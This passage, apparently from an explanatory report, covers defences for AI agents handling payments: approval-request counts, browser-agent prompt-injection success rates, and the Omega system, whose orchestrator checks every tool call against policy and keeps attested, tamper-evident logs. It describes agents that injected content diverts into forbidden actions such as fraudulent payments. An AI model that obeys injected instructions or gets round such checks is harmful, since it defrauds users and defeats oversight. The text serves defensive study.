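Neither team measured how often this happens with agents. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many times an agent would have to ask for approval, and assumed that a person would stop every harmful action. Their claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo depends partly on this assumption. With o3-mini, the number of approval requests fell from 48.2 for an ordinary agent to 32.4 with labels and 18.8 with FIDES. People may read 19 requests more carefully than 48, but the experiment did not test this.

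In a benchmark where browser agents had to post a comment or vote for a post, attackers diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. Prudentia resisted every attack without asking the user anything, because it could do these tasks without reading what other people had written.

Repeated attempts help an attacker here too. If an employee approved 5% of fraudulent payment requests, an attacker who submitted 20 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

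The wording of the question matters too. "Pay 4,860 euros to supplier S-2041?" gives the clerk no reason to refuse, because the company does owe that supplier 4,860 euros. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data. The clerk might then read, "This account number came from an email and differs from the one on file." That warning would prompt a careful clerk to call the supplier.

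### Proving that the policy was in force

People outside the company, such as an insurer that covers payment fraud, may also want evidence that the assistant obeyed its policy, especially if the assistant runs on rented machines. Verifiable computation can help provide that evidence, because a program can check a rule such as "pay only accounts on file".

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega for this purpose. It uses hardware attestation and runs many agents inside one isolated environment, with three levels of privilege:

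- The highest level holds a small monitor that starts the system and sets up the other levels.
- The middle level holds the orchestrator, which checks every tool call and every message between agents against the policy.
- The lowest level holds the agents and the language model. The hardware prevents them from changing anything at the levels above.

An agent that follows an injected prompt can therefore request a forbidden payment, but it cannot disable the check. The orchestrator also keeps a tamper-evident log that links each action to the agent, its input and the policy in force. A user can request the log along with an attestation report that identifies the agent's code, the model and the other components.

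Agents can be isolated without making the system impractically slow. A separate isolated machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start, and one server can run only about 500 of them. Omega avoids both problems by running agents in one shared environment, and Bodea and colleagues report that it performs as well as a system without this protection. In their tests, its policies prevented a range of attacks from a benchmark for tool-using agents.

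An orchestrator can enforce a rule that payments go only to accounts on file. Proof that it did so can be more useful than Jin and colleagues' proof that a guardrail ran, because applying the rule requires no judgement about meaning. If the orchestrator applied it to every payment and the list of accounts was correct, no payment went to an unknown account.

Omega doesn't protect against physical attacks on the machine or side-channel leaks. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when the system approved it. The proof covers only what happens inside the system. If an employee added the thief's account to the list without calling the supplier, the payment would comply with the policy, and the log would correctly record that it did.
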